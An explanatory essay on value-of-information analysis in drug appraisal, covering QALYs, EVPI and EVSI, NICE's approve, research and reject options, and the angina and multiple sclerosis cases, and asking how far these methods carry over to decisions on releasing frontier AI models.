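# Applying value-of-information methods from drug appraisal to the regulation of AI risk

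## How drug appraisal chooses between adopting a treatment and studying it further

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the evaluation of treatments' benefits and costs to advise a health system on which to fund. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) does this, and Australia and Canada have similar bodies. These bodies increasingly have to decide at about the time a drug gets its licence. *A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) points out that this is when the evidence about the drug is least mature. A trial may have lasted six months for a disease that lasts ten years. Health economists have a formal method, value-of-information analysis, that helps an appraiser choose between paying for a treatment now, paying for it while researchers collect more evidence, and holding it back until they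 have finished. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after learning something instead of before.

Developers of artificial intelligence and the governments that regulate them seem to face a similar choice. A frontier model (a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time) may do a great deal of good and may also help somebody do serious harm, and at release nobody knows how much of either to expect. More testing would provide some information, but it would also take time, during which people would either go without the model or use it while its benefits and harms were still uncertain. How much the drug appraisers' method could help depends on whether its requirements can be met: a common unit for good and bad outcomes, a probability for each outcome, a study that could change the decision, and a way to reverse an adoption that turns out badly.

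### QALYs, the threshold and net benefit

NICE judges whether the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for a drug. A separate regulator licenses drugs, judging whether they are safe and effective enough to sell. NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, around 70 a year.

The judgement is hard because the money has other uses. If the NHS pays for a costly new treatment, it provides less of other care, and other patients lose health as a result. Claxton and Palmer's team therefore compares the health a treatment gives its own patients with the health that the extra spending takes from everybody else, and a drug can fail that comparison even if it is better than every earlier treatment.

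To compare a hip replacement with a cancer drug, NICE has to measure the benefits of both in one unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of one, so the unit reflects both how long a treatment extends life and how it affects quality of life. A treatment that gives a patient two more years at a quality of 0.7 yields 1.4 QALYs, as does one that adds no time but raises quality from 0.5 to 0.7 for seven years.

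The cost-effectiveness threshold is the most that a health system will ordinarily pay for one extra QALY. For many years NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000. The government has since raised it to £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE applied the new range even to appraisals already under way. NICE defended the government's role by arguing that in a tax-funded service the elected government should decide how much to spend overall. The change is expected to add only three to five approvals of medicines or uses of medicines a year. For ultra-rare diseases, NICE can use a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

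In theory, the threshold should equal what the NHS pays for a QALY in the services that a new drug displaces. The old range was not based on any measurement of that amount, and the government set the new one. The threshold is partly a policy choice, but it still works because everyone in an appraisal uses the same figure.

With a threshold in hand, health and money go on one scale. Net benefit is health gained, valued at a fixed rate per QALY, minus cost. For a new treatment compared with the existing one, the incremental net benefit per patient is

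$$\text{INB} = K\,\Delta_e - \Delta_c$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the extra QALYs, $\Delta_c$ the extra cost and $K$ the threshold. Dividing everything by $K$ gives the answer in QALYs instead of pounds and leaves the ranking of treatments unchanged.

A hypothetical treatment costs £6,500 more per patient than current care. If NICE values a QALY at £35,000, the top of its range, and the treatment gives each patient an extra 0.3 QALYs, its net benefit per patient is £10,500 − £6,500 = £4,000. If it gives only 0.1, its net benefit is £3,500 − £6,500 = −£3,000. The patients who take it are still better off, but other patients lose the care that the £6,500 would have paid for.

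Now suppose the evidence so far gives the good case a probability of 0.6 and the bad case 0.4. Expected net benefit is 0.6 × £4,000 − 0.4 × £3,000 = £1,200 per patient. With a QALY valued at £25,000, net benefit would be £1,000 in the good case and −£4,000 in the bad case, an expected loss of £1,000, so changing the threshold alone can reverse the result.

### Why a doubtful treatment may still deserve adoption

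People trained in clinical trials would be reluctant to adopt a treatment with a four-in-ten chance of a loss. They usually start from the hypothesis that a new treatment is no better than the old one, and reject that hypothesis only when the data would be very surprising if it were true. Applied to net benefit, this approach means dividing the average net benefit in the trial by its standard error and adopting the treatment only if the result is large enough to be statistically significant.

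Karl Claxton, a health economist at the University of York, rejected this rule. In *The irrelevance of inference* (1999), he argued that adoption should depend on expected net benefit, and that uncertainty bears on a separate question, whether to do more research. *Why health economists do not care about statistical significance?* (2020), a commentary on the paper, explains why. Patients will get one treatment or the other, so an appraiser who waits for significance has in effect chosen the old one. Mistakes in either direction are equally bad, because health lost by keeping an inferior old treatment matters as much as health lost by adopting an inferior new one. The appraiser should therefore choose the treatment with the higher mean net benefit, regardless of which is current practice. Rejecting a new treatment because its positive mean net benefit is statistically insignificant gives up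 that expected benefit, which in the invented case is £1,200 for every patient who goes without.

Claxton's 1999 argument rests on a weak premise, that the decision can't be postponed. This is true for a patient in a clinic this afternoon, but a health system is choosing for many years of patients and can use the old treatment for now and switch later. Claxton's own department later amended the theory to allow for this. The University of York's *Characterising uncertainty and value of information in health care decisions* describes its work on when to withhold a treatment that looks cost-effective, for instance when widespread use would prevent valuable research or commit money that a later reversal could not recover. The 1999 argument still holds up quite well as a claim that what counts is expected net benefit to everyone affected, now and later, but it is incomplete as a rule for accepting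 or rejecting a treatment when it is first appraised.

Choosing the treatment with the highest expected net benefit also assumes risk neutrality, as Kunst, Wilson and colleagues (2020) state in *Computing the Expected Value of Sample Information Efficiently*. A risk-neutral payer treats a gamble that averages £1,200 as exactly as good as £1,200 for certain. This is a tolerable assumption for a public payer that makes dozens of these decisions a year, each small relative to its budget, but it is much harder to accept where one of the possible losses is catastrophic.

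The theory also requires probabilities, but it places few restrictions on their sources. In *Bayesian Value-of-Information Analysis*, Claxton, Neumann and colleagues (2001) evaluated donepezil, then a new drug for Alzheimer's disease. The drug's trial had run for 24 weeks and had collected no data on costs or quality of life. To judge whether American patients should get it, the team simulated patients moving in six-week steps between mild, moderate and severe disease, between home and nursing home, and eventually to death. A registry of 1,145 patients supplied the natural rate of decline, and a survey of 679 pairs of patients and carers supplied the quality-of-life scores.

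The biggest uncertainty was how long the drug kept working, and there was no control group for comparison after week 24. The modellers therefore asked clinical experts, and turned the thirteen replies into a probability distribution with a mean of 78 weeks and a standard deviation of 47. The wide spread reflects how little the experts agreed or knew. The method can be used with such a distribution to calculate what it would be worth to replace expert opinion with data.

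When Claxton and Neumann's team wrote, American law had just changed the standard for economic claims about drugs from "substantial evidence" to "competent and reliable scientific evidence", without making clear what would qualify. They proposed that regulators treat evidence as good enough when collecting more would cost more than it was worth. On that view, a uniform standard of proof makes little sense. If two treatments are each backed by the same small trial, the one for a million patients needs more study than the one for a few hundred, because a mistake would do much more harm.

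### What a study is worth

ISPOR, the professional society for health economists, published two guides to value-of-information analysis in 2020. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that wrong decisions under a fixed budget lead to worse health, so evidence that makes them less likely has a value that analysts can estimate. *Value of information analytical methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) shows how to compute four measures, from the value of eliminating all uncertainty to the net value of a particular study.

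All of them start from the same simulation. The analyst gives every uncertain input a probability distribution, draws a set of values, runs the model to get the net benefit of each treatment, and repeats this many times. The result is a table in which each row contains one possible set of input values and the net benefit of each treatment given those values.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding, and so a ceiling on what research can be worth. *Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) gives the usual definition:

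$$\text{EVPI} = E_{\theta}\Big[\max_t \text{NB}_t(\theta)\Big] - \max_t E_{\theta}\Big[\text{NB}_t(\theta)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for everything uncertain, $t$ for the treatments on offer, and $E_\theta$ for an average over the possible values of $\theta$. The formula subtracts the payoff from choosing first and learning afterwards from the payoff from learning first and choosing afterwards. For the invented treatment, an appraiser who learned the truth first would adopt it in the good case and gain £4,000, and would keep the old treatment in the bad case and gain nothing. That averages 0.6 × £4,000 = £2,400. Adopting on present evidence averages £1,200. EVPI is the difference, £1,200 per patient. There is a quicker route to the same figure: adoption is a mistake with probability 0.4, the mistake costs £3,000, and 0.4 × £3,000 = £1,200. (That EVPI equals the expected net benefit here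 is a coincidence of the numbers.)

A variant, the expected value of partial perfect information, applies the same subtraction to a single input or group of inputs and averages over the rest. It shows which inputs' uncertainty matters to the decision. In the Alzheimer's model, an analyst could use it to decide whether to study the duration of the drug's effect or the cost of nursing homes. The result also helps the analyst choose the kind of study, since measuring a drug's effect may require an experiment and measuring costs may not.

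Real studies leave some doubt behind. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular, imperfect study or test. Kunst and Wilson's team write it as

$$\text{EVSI} = E_{X}\Big[\max_t E_{\theta\mid X}\big[\text{NB}_t(\theta)\big]\Big] - \max_t E_{\theta}\Big[\text{NB}_t(\theta)\Big]$$

where $X$ is the data that the study might produce. The analyst simulates a possible result, updates the probabilities in the light of it, picks the treatment that then looks best, and averages over all the results that might have come up.

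Suppose a study of the invented treatment gives the right result four times in five, whichever case is true. A favourable result has probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and it raises the probability of the good case to 0.48 / 0.56, about 0.86. Expected net benefit is then £3,000, so the appraiser adopts the treatment. After an unfavourable result, the probability of the good case is about 0.27 and expected net benefit is roughly −£1,090, so the appraiser keeps the old treatment. Studying first and then deciding yields an average of 0.56 × £3,000 = £1,680 per patient, compared with £1,200 without the study. EVSI is the difference, £480 per patient, which is less than half of EVPI.

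If the study's accuracy is two-thirds or lower, its value falls to zero. Its result would still shift the probabilities, but never far enough to change the appraiser's decision, and in this framework evidence has value only if it could change the decision.

What remains is to subtract the price. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) defines the expected net benefit of sampling, the net benefit of a study, as its EVSI minus its cost. When EVSI is a figure per patient, the analyst first multiplies it by the number of patients whose treatment the result can still affect:

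$$\text{ENBS} = N \times \text{EVSI} - C_{\text{study}}$$

If EVPI exceeds the cost of a study, the study is worth considering further, but that isn't enough to justify funding it, because the study will provide only part of EVPI and will provide it late. Funding is justified if the net benefit of sampling is positive. Net benefit also determines how large the trial should be. Each additional participant adds to the cost but provides less information than the last, so the best size is the one with the greatest net benefit. Sample sizes in medicine are usually chosen to limit the chance of false positives and false negatives on one clinical outcome, without considering how much the answer is worth.

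### Approve, approve with research, only in research, reject

Combining the decisions about adoption and research gives an HTA body four options. It can **approve** a treatment for general use and ask for no further study. It can choose **approval with research**, which allows general use while researchers collect more evidence. It can choose **only in research**, which limits the treatment to patients in a suitable study until the evidence has been collected. Or it can **reject** the treatment and commission no further research.

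*Informing a decision framework* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2012), a report on when NICE should confine a treatment to research, sets out which circumstances lead to which option. The first question is whether the treatment looks cost-effective on present evidence. If it does, and there is little doubt about it, NICE approves the treatment. If there is doubt worth resolving, the choice depends on whether researchers can still do the necessary study once anyone can get the treatment.

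Research often cannot continue once a treatment is in general use. Patients will not volunteer for a trial if random assignment may deny them a drug that their doctor could simply prescribe, ethics committees may object, and the manufacturer, with its sales secure, has little reason to pay for the trial. The appraisal body then has to weigh current patients' gain from early access against future patients' gain from a better-informed decision. If future patients would gain more, the body recommends the treatment only in research, even though it looks cost-effective. If research and general use can continue together, approval with research is the natural choice, provided that the study is worth its cost. But if a steep price cut is due shortly before the study would report, it may be sensible to approve the treatment now and reconsider research after the cut.

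For a treatment that does not look cost-effective, the usual options are rejection or use only in research, depending on whether further study is worth paying for. Approval with research is right only if the study could not be done any other way and its net value exceeds the loss from using a poor-value treatment in the meantime. This can happen when the evidence comes only from wide use, such as the rate of a rare side effect or the improvement that comes as doctors gain practice. Claxton and Palmer's team set both conditions because the appraisal body is knowingly giving up some of patients' net benefit to get information.

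The sequence has a second, longer branch for treatments with irrecoverable costs, which are adoption costs that the health system does not get back if it later reverses the decision.

### A worked example

The invented treatment has a population of 10,000 new patients a year for ten years, or 100,000 in all. A £10 million study would establish for certain, after three years, whether the good case or the bad case is true. There is no discounting, so a pound in year ten counts the same as a pound today.

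*Approve.* All 100,000 patients get the treatment, at an expected £1,200 each. The total is £120 million.

Under the "only in research" option, the 30,000 patients outside the study get the old treatment for three years, and their net benefit is zero. There is a 0.6 probability that the study's result is favourable, in which case the remaining 70,000 patients get the new treatment and gain £4,000 each, or £280 million in total. Otherwise they stay on the old treatment and gain nothing. The average gain is £168 million, or £158 million after subtracting the cost of the study.

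Under *approval with research*, the first 30,000 patients get the treatment, with an expected gain of £1,200 each, or £36 million in all. The study reports as before, and the health system continues or stops the treatment based on the results, which is worth £168 million. Subtracting £10 million leaves £194 million.

| Decision | Years 1–3 (30,000 patients) | Years 4–10 (70,000 patients) | Study | Total |
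|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | £0 | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Approve | £36m | £84m | £0 | £120m |
| Only in research | £0 | £168m | −£10m | £158m |
| Approval with research | £36m | £168m | −£10m | £194m |

These figures leave out the study's participants. Under "only in research", some patients would get the treatment during the first three years. A thousand of them would add an expected £1.2 million, which is too little to change the ranking.

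The formulas give the same answer. If perfect information arrived on the first day, it would be worth £1,200 for each of 100,000 patients, or £120 million. The study's information arrives after three years and helps only 70,000 of them, so it is worth £84 million. The net benefit of the study is £74 million. Adding the £120 million from plain approval gives £194 million.

Approval with research is the best option here because the example assumes that patients get early access, the study recruits as well as it would without approval, and the treatment can be withdrawn cleanly if the results are bad. If approval made the study impossible, the choice would be between approving the treatment, worth £120 million, and withholding it during the study, worth £158 million. The appraiser should then withhold the treatment even though its expected net benefit is positive and patients in the first three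 years would lose £36 million of that benefit.

That verdict holds only if the study is quick and accurate. Each extra year of waiting lowers the value of "only in research" by £24 million, so a five-year study instead of a three-year one would reduce it to £110 million, less than plain approval is worth. With the study that is right four times in five, "only in research" falls to £107.6 million, while approval with research is still worth £143.6 million.

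As the probability of the good case rises, the best choice moves from rejection toward approval. If the perfect three-year study can run alongside approval, the best choice is rejection below about 4%, use only in research from there to 43%, approval with research up to about 95%, and approval alone above that. Expected net benefit turns positive at 43%. If approval rules out the study, use only in research remains the best choice up to about 69%, so approval should sometimes wait even when the treatment is more likely than not to be worth having.

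A price cut can remove the need for a study. If the manufacturer cut the cost per patient by £3,000, the net benefit would be zero in the bad case and £7,000 in the good case. Adoption would not be a mistake in either case, so the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) would be zero, and the appraiser could approve the treatment without knowing which case was true.

### How far NICE uses the calculations

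NICE has adopted the framework but has mostly not used its calculations. According to the University of York, the 2008 edition of NICE's methods guide required simulation to analyse uncertainty and recommended value-of-information analysis. York says the 2013 edition kept both provisions and based its advice on only-in-research decisions on York's principles. York wrote this account to demonstrate the influence of its own research, and the account describes NICE's guidance but does not show whether the methods were used in practice.

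The evidence suggests, however, that NICE makes little use of value-of-information analysis in practice. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types* found little sign of it in NICE's cancer drug appraisals beyond estimates of the probability that a drug was cost-effective. The sample was small and consisted of published summaries, so committees may have used such reasoning without writing it down. Slides in *Value of Information Analysis*, from PCORI, an American funder of medical research, suggest institutional causes: NICE can recommend research but has no remit to commission it, its recommendations have had limited effect on the bodies that do, and it is under pressure to work faster.

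The restrictive option exists in practice. The British health economics institute OHE (2016) lists the four labels in NICE's statistics as recommended, optimised (roughly, recommended for some of the eligible patients), only in research, and not recommended. NICE used the research label just sixteen times between 1999 and early 2007, in about 4% of its recommendations.

The situation outside NICE is similar. The Society for Medical Decision Making (SMDM) told prospective students of a 2026 course that the methods had rarely been used to set research priorities or design studies. It blamed unfamiliarity, measures that are hard to interpret, doubts about the assumptions and the burden of computing. Computing is now less of an obstacle. An EVSI calculation could once take weeks or months, but Kunst and Wilson's team compare four approximations that make it feasible for realistic models. Twenty-odd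 years of use have therefore shown that asking the method's questions helps a committee, but they provide much less evidence about whether committees will act on its numbers.

### The AI decision to set beside it

There is usually no equivalent of NICE to decide whether a frontier AI model should be released. In the United States and Europe, the developer generally makes that decision without a public body's prior approval, although regulators and courts can intervene afterwards. NICE at least tries to count the patients who lose as well as those who gain. An AI developer receives the revenue from a release, while much of any harm would fall on people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders.

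A developer's options resemble the four in medicine. It can keep a model inside the company. It can open the model to selected testers or customers, which resembles "only in research" if somebody is studying what happens. It can offer the model to the public through a service it runs itself, where it can watch how people use the model and change the terms. This allows conditional deployment, the counterpart of "approval with research", in which the developer or a regulator can tighten, loosen or withdraw the terms of release as evidence arrives. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, but it cannot recall the copies afterwards.

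The evidence about an AI model differs in kind from the evidence about a drug. Before release, it consists largely of the developer's own tests of what the model can do and whether its safeguards hold, sometimes with checks by outside evaluators. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help, come closest to a clinical trial. But they measure task performance, and AI has no equivalent of the QALY or the cost-effectiveness threshold for translating that into a probability of harm, let alone a net benefit in pounds.

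## A heart treatment with costs that could not be recovered

Enhanced external counterpulsation is a treatment for chronic stable angina, recurring chest pain that occurs when narrowed arteries restrict blood flow to the heart. Staff wrap inflatable cuffs around the patient's calves and thighs, and a machine inflates and deflates them to increase blood flow to the heart muscle and reduce the heart's workload. A course typically takes 35 one-hour sessions over four to seven weeks, alongside the patient's ordinary care. The health system has to buy the machines and cannot recover that money if doctors later stop using them.

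Britain's National Institute for Health Research commissioned an assessment of the treatment like those NICE uses. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2011) reworked it in *Uncertainty, evidence and irrecoverable costs* to show how an appraiser could choose between the four options. NICE never appraised the treatment, so the case shows what an appraiser using the method would have recommended rather than what the NHS did. McKenna and Claxton (2011) argue in *Addressing Adoption and Research Design Decisions Simultaneously* that analysts can evaluate adoption and research together within the time and budget of a normal policy decision.

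### One trial and five experts

According to the same team's longer report, *Informing a decision framework* (2012), only one randomised trial had compared the treatment with an inactive version. The trial found a gain in quality of life of about 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full health, but the estimate was imprecise, with a standard deviation in the team's model of about half its size. The trial followed patients for only 12 months.

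To estimate how long the benefit lasts, the team asked five experts how likely a patient was to keep it in each year after the first. Their pooled answers averaged 76% for the second year, 74% for the third and 72% for each later year, which implies that about 40% of surviving patients would still benefit in the fourth year.

A machine costs £90,000 and lasts ten years. If it treats 12 patients a year, it accounts for about £900 of the £4,347 cost of a course of treatment.

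### The framework's questions in order

Claxton and colleagues arrange the decision as seven questions. Some answers settle the matter early, so an appraiser does not always need all seven.

*Is the treatment cost-effective on present evidence?* It is, but only just. Counting repeat sessions, the treatment costs £4,744 per patient and adds 0.245 QALYs, or £19,391 per QALY. The team's main results use a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, the bottom of NICE's range at the time, which gives a net benefit of £149 per patient. About 110,000 people already had angina that the treatment might help, and another 9,500 would join them each year, so ten years of use would yield a net gain of 1,405 QALYs, worth £28 million.

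*Are there significant irrecoverable costs?* The machines make up 19% of the total cost. The courses of treatment are a less obvious irrecoverable cost. The NHS pays for each course within weeks, but the patient's benefit builds up over years. On average, it takes 14 years for the health gained from a course to outweigh its cost, by which time the modelled patient, who starts at 64, is 78.

A slow return like this affects the decision only if treatment can wait. Angina is chronic, so patients who go without the treatment this year can usually have it in three years. Some will die or get worse before then, and the appraiser has to count those losses too.

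*Does more research seem worthwhile?* In the team's simulation, the treatment had only a 43% chance of being cost-effective, but its expected net benefit was positive because the large possible gains slightly outweighed the more frequent losses. EVPI was 9,287 QALYs, or £186 million. That is more than six times the expected gain from adoption, and far more than the £1.5 million to £10 million a trial would cost.

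The team found that settling the size of the gain in the first year would be worth at most 8,511 QALYs, compared with 2,709 for settling how long the benefit lasts, even though the only randomised trial had stopped at 12 months. The model carries the first-year gain forward for as long as a patient responds, so any error in that gain is repeated in every later year.

This ranking depends on how the team modelled its uncertainty about how long the benefit would last. As a check, the team replaced the experts' year-by-year estimates with three scenarios, in which the benefit lasted one year, four years or a lifetime, and weighted them to match the experts' answers. Finding out which scenario was true then accounted for 13,202 of the 14,146 QALYs at stake. An appraiser using the scenarios would therefore have wanted a long follow-up study instead of the short trial supported by the year-by-year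 estimates.

*Is the research possible after approval?* Measuring the first-year gain reliably requires a randomised trial, which the team thought unlikely once any patient could get the treatment. Somebody also has to be willing to do the research, and NICE had no credible way to hold a manufacturer to a promise of further study. Withdrawing a treatment over a missing study would deny it to new patients on the same evidence that had justified it for earlier ones.

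*Will prices or evidence change anyway?* The team found no rival treatment in development and no other trial in progress. Future prices were harder to predict, because a device has no single patent expiry after which cheap copies appear. The team also tested an extreme case in which a new device made counterpulsation obsolete after five years. Even then, a trial with one year of follow-up would be worth its cost if it reported within four years.

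*Do the benefits of research exceed its costs?* This question revisits the value of research, now for a realistic study. The team compared trials with one, two, three and four years of follow-up. Longer trials would provide more information, but the losses from the delay would exceed the value of that information. Research was likely to be worthwhile if its results were available within about eight years.

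*Do the benefits of approval exceed its costs?* The costs here are the research that approval would prevent and the money it would commit. The table gives each decision's net health gain over rejecting the treatment, in QALYs across all patients.

| Decision | Trial reports after 3 years | Trial reports after 7 years |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Approve | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Approval with research, if possible | 3,982 | 2,434 |
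| Only in research | 7,596 | 4,012 |

"Only in research" is the best choice in both columns. If approval would prevent the trial, waiting for a three-year trial yields more than five times the gain from approval. Even if the trial could go ahead after approval, waiting is better by 3,614 QALYs, or £72 million. Much of the reason is that 110,000 people already have angina. Under approval with research, the NHS would start buying machines and treating these patients before it knew whether the treatment was worth its cost, whereas if it waits, those who survive can still have the treatment if the trial goes well.

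The figures for the two research options are somewhat too high because they leave out the cost of the trial, which is at most about 500 QALYs, and assume the trial would settle the question completely, which no real trial would. Neither correction seems large enough to make immediate approval the best option. The threshold matters much more. At £30,000 per QALY, the expected gain from adoption rises from 1,405 to 16,334 QALYs and EVPI falls to 2,774, so there is much less reason to wait. The recommendation applies to a treatment priced almost exactly at the threshold, but this is common because companies with patents tend to charge as much as the threshold allows.

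### How other answers change the decision

Claxton's team asked the same questions about drugs for three other conditions. One of these, clopidogrel, prevents blood clots in patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Like counterpulsation, it repays its early costs slowly, and a year's treatment breaks even after five years. But a patient in an emergency cannot wait for a trial to report, so the team did not count the slow return as a significant irrecoverable cost. The valuable research was again a randomised trial that approval would probably prevent. If the trial was certain to happen, waiting for it was better only if it reported within three years, and a less certain trial would have had to report sooner. The team doubted that a trial would be quick and certain enough, and favoured approval.

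Omalizumab, for severe asthma in children, cost £93,844 per QALY. In the simulation it had no chance of being cost-effective at a threshold of £20,000 or £30,000 per QALY, so more research had no value and the appraiser could reject the drug without requesting any.

For psoriatic arthritis, much of the value of further research lay in learning how the disease progresses, which researchers can study while patients take an approved drug. The team suggested approving etanercept, which NICE already recommended, alongside further research, and possibly limiting two competing drugs to use in research.

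In a numerical example from the 2012 report, the appraiser can wait for a price cut instead of a trial. A drug's patent is about to expire, and there is an even chance that its price will then fall. With no irrecoverable cost, approving the drug now yields 6,288 QALYs and waiting yields 6,044. Claxton and colleagues then add an irrecoverable cost equal to 1,000 QALYs. This reduces the yield from approving now to 5,288 QALYs, but the yield from waiting only to 5,463, because a health system that waits pays the cost only if the price falls.

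### Adding an irrecoverable cost to the worked example

The invented treatment from the previous section can show how large an irrecoverable cost has to be before waiting is better. It had 100,000 patients over ten years, a 0.6 probability of the good case, and a study that established after three years whether the good case held. Suppose adopting the treatment also requires spending $K$ on equipment with no resale value.

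Approval with research was worth £194 million. The health system now buys the equipment on the first day whatever the study later finds, so the value falls to £194 million − $K$. Only in research was worth £158 million. Here the health system buys the equipment only after a favourable result, which has a probability of 0.6, so the value falls to £158 million − $0.6K$. In millions of pounds, waiting is better when

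$$158 - 0.6K > 194 - K \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 0.4K > 36 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad K > 90$$

Waiting gives up £36 million of expected benefit to patients in the first three years, but it saves all of $K$ in the bad case, which has a probability of 0.4. The expected saving equals the lost benefit when $K$ is £90 million.

| Decision | K = £0 | K = £50m | K = £90m | K = £150m | K = £250m |
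|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | £120m | £70m | £30m | −£30m | −£130m |
| Approval with research | £194m | £144m | £104m | £44m | −£56m |
| Only in research | £158m | £128m | £104m | £68m | £8m |

If the equipment costs more than about £263 million, rejecting the treatment is best. If it costs between £90 million and £120 million, the treatment has a positive expected net benefit even after that cost, and the study could run alongside general use, but the health system still does better by waiting.

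The value of $K$ at which waiting becomes better also depends on the length of the study. Patients lose £12 million in expected benefit for each year of waiting, which raises that value by £30 million. It is £30 million for a one-year study and £150 million for a five-year study.

Ordinary appraisals can miss this effect because, as Claxton and colleagues explain, they spread the cost of equipment over all the patients it should treat during its life. Equipment costing £90 million would appear as £900 per patient, about the same as the cost per patient of a counterpulsation machine. If the health system dropped the treatment after three years and 30,000 patients, the accounts would show £27 million of equipment costs, although the system had spent all £90 million.

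Stopping a treatment can also cost money, for example to retrain staff or move patients safely to something else. Eckermann and Willan (2006), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, show that such costs reduce the value of research on a treatment already in use. In the invented case, stopping after a bad result avoids a loss of £210 million across the remaining 70,000 patients. If stopping costs £$R$ million, the study is worth £$0.4 \times (210 - R)$ million before subtracting its own cost. Once $R$ reaches 210, the study is worth nothing, because the health system would keep the treatment even after learning that it was bad. As with equipment, waiting becomes better than approval with research when $R$ reaches 90, since the health system pays to stop only in the bad case. In the extreme case, nobody can reverse the adoption at any price, as with the release of an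 open-weight model.

### Which questions carry over to an AI model

A regulator or developer can ask the same question about an AI model: whether releasing it commits costs that a later withdrawal would not recover. Businesses may rewrite software and retrain staff around a model, and much of that spending is wasted if the model is withdrawn. The cost of training the model does not count, because the developer has already spent that money before deciding whether to release it.

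It also makes sense to ask whether the necessary research can be done after a model's release, but the answer may not be the same as for a drug. Randomised trials of a drug tend to stop once it is in general use. A developer that releases a model through its own service can observe how people use it, which is evidence it could not have collected beforehand. An uplift study, however, is harder to run after release, because people in the comparison group can use the model at home.

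The question of whether prices or evidence will change anyway also applies to AI as worded. For an AI model, the answer will almost always be yes. A developer may replace a model within months, so hardly anyone could still be using it when a three-year study ends. Such a study would be worthwhile only if its findings also applied to later models.

The question of whether research is worthwhile applies only in part to AI. Without a common unit of outcome, a developer can still ask whether any possible test result would change its decision, but it cannot judge whether a useful test is worth its cost, because that requires an estimate of net benefit. The question about cost-effectiveness and the final comparisons of benefits and costs also require such an estimate, so they cannot apply to AI until somebody supplies a unit and a threshold.

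The costs and benefits of AI may also come in a different order. Counterpulsation costs money at once, and its benefits come over many years. An AI model may be useful from its first day, while the most serious harm, if it happens, comes much later. Early evidence after release could then look equally good whether or not the release was a mistake.

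## Multiple sclerosis drugs: paying for treatment while collecting evidence

In 2002, NICE turned down four drugs for multiple sclerosis, a disease of the nervous system that disables many patients over several decades. The NHS paid for them anyway, at an estimated £50 million a year, while doctors spent ten years finding out whether they worked well enough to be worth the price. This was the NHS's first risk-sharing scheme, in which a drug's price depends on how well it turns out to work.

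Three of the drugs were versions of interferon beta and the fourth was glatiramer acetate. In trials lasting two to three years, they had reduced relapses (sudden flare-ups of symptoms) by about 30%. The evidence that they slowed lasting disability was weaker, and most of the potential QALY gains depended on that effect. The drugs might be good value if the early effect on disability persisted for many years, but no trial had run long enough to show whether it did.

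Patients' groups, doctors and manufacturers opposed NICE's refusal. NICE itself had suggested that the government look for a cost-effective way to supply the drugs. Talks with the manufacturers began in September 2001, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of Parliament. The government announced the scheme on 4 February 2002, the day NICE issued its guidance.

### The terms of the scheme

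The Department of Health's *Cost effective provision of disease modifying therapies for people with multiple sclerosis* (2002) set out the terms. From May 2002, the NHS had to fund the drugs for every patient who met criteria written by the neurologists' professional association. In England and Wales, 7,500 to 9,000 people were expected to qualify. A year's treatment would cost between £5,823 and £8,942. Each drug had to meet a threshold of £36,000 per QALY, although NICE had generally accepted no more than £30,000 without special reasons. The Department justified the higher figure by citing benefits that NICE's model had left out, such as savings on social care for severely disabled people. The manufacturers cut the prices of three of the four products at the start.

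In return, clinics would score the disability of at least 5,000 patients every year for up to ten years, on a scale from 0 (a normal examination) to 10 (death from the disease). At 6, a patient needs a stick to walk 100 metres. Every two years, analysts would compare each drug's benefit with the target its manufacturer had agreed to. If the drug fell short by more than 20% at the first review, or more than 10% at later ones, the NHS would pay a lower price for the next two years to bring the cost per QALY back to £36,000.

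The calculation needs three numbers: the worsening that patients would have suffered without treatment ($U$), the worsening expected with treatment ($T$), and the worsening that doctors actually observed ($A$). In simplified form,

$$\text{shortfall} = 1 - \frac{U - A}{U - T}$$

Only $A$ comes from the patients in the scheme. Suppose records of earlier patients suggest that untreated people would worsen by 10 points on some scale, and trials suggest that a drug slows worsening by 30%. The target is then 7 points, an expected benefit of 3. If the treated patients worsen by 8 points, the benefit is 2 and the shortfall is a third, which is enough to trigger a price cut. But if untreated patients would have worsened by 12 points, the target should have been 8.4 and the drug has done better than expected. If they would have worsened by only 8, the drug has done nothing and the shortfall is 100%.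 Nobody in the scheme could observe $U$, and a 20% error in it is enough to produce either mistake.

### An untreated group from Canada

A randomised trial would have measured $U$ directly. Pickin, Cooper and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Multiple Sclerosis Risk Sharing Scheme Monitoring Study* why the scheme did not include one. Many patients and doctors would have refused a trial that randomly assigned some patients to no treatment, because the drugs were already known to reduce relapses. Randomly assigning patients among the four products would have avoided that objection, but the manufacturers would not accept it.

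The scheme therefore used a historical comparison group of patients whom doctors had followed before the drugs were widely available. The first such group came from London, Ontario, where researchers had data on about 1,000 patients over an average of 25 years. Analysts used these records to build a Markov model, a table of the chances that a patient with a given disability score will have each possible score a year later. They applied the table to the British patients' starting scores to predict how those patients would have fared untreated.

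The two-year results appeared in December 2009 in *Multiple sclerosis risk sharing scheme* (Boggild, Palace and colleagues, 2009). They showed a shortfall of 113%, meaning that treated patients had done worse than the model predicted for untreated people. The pricing formula, followed literally, would have cut the drugs' prices to almost nothing. When the team used patients' raw starting scores, instead of adjusting them by a rule that allowed no improvement, the shortfall became −72%, which meant the drugs had worked far better than expected. Another way of filling in missing data gave a shortfall of 156%. Boggild and colleagues concluded that it was too early to judge, and the parties postponed any decision on price.

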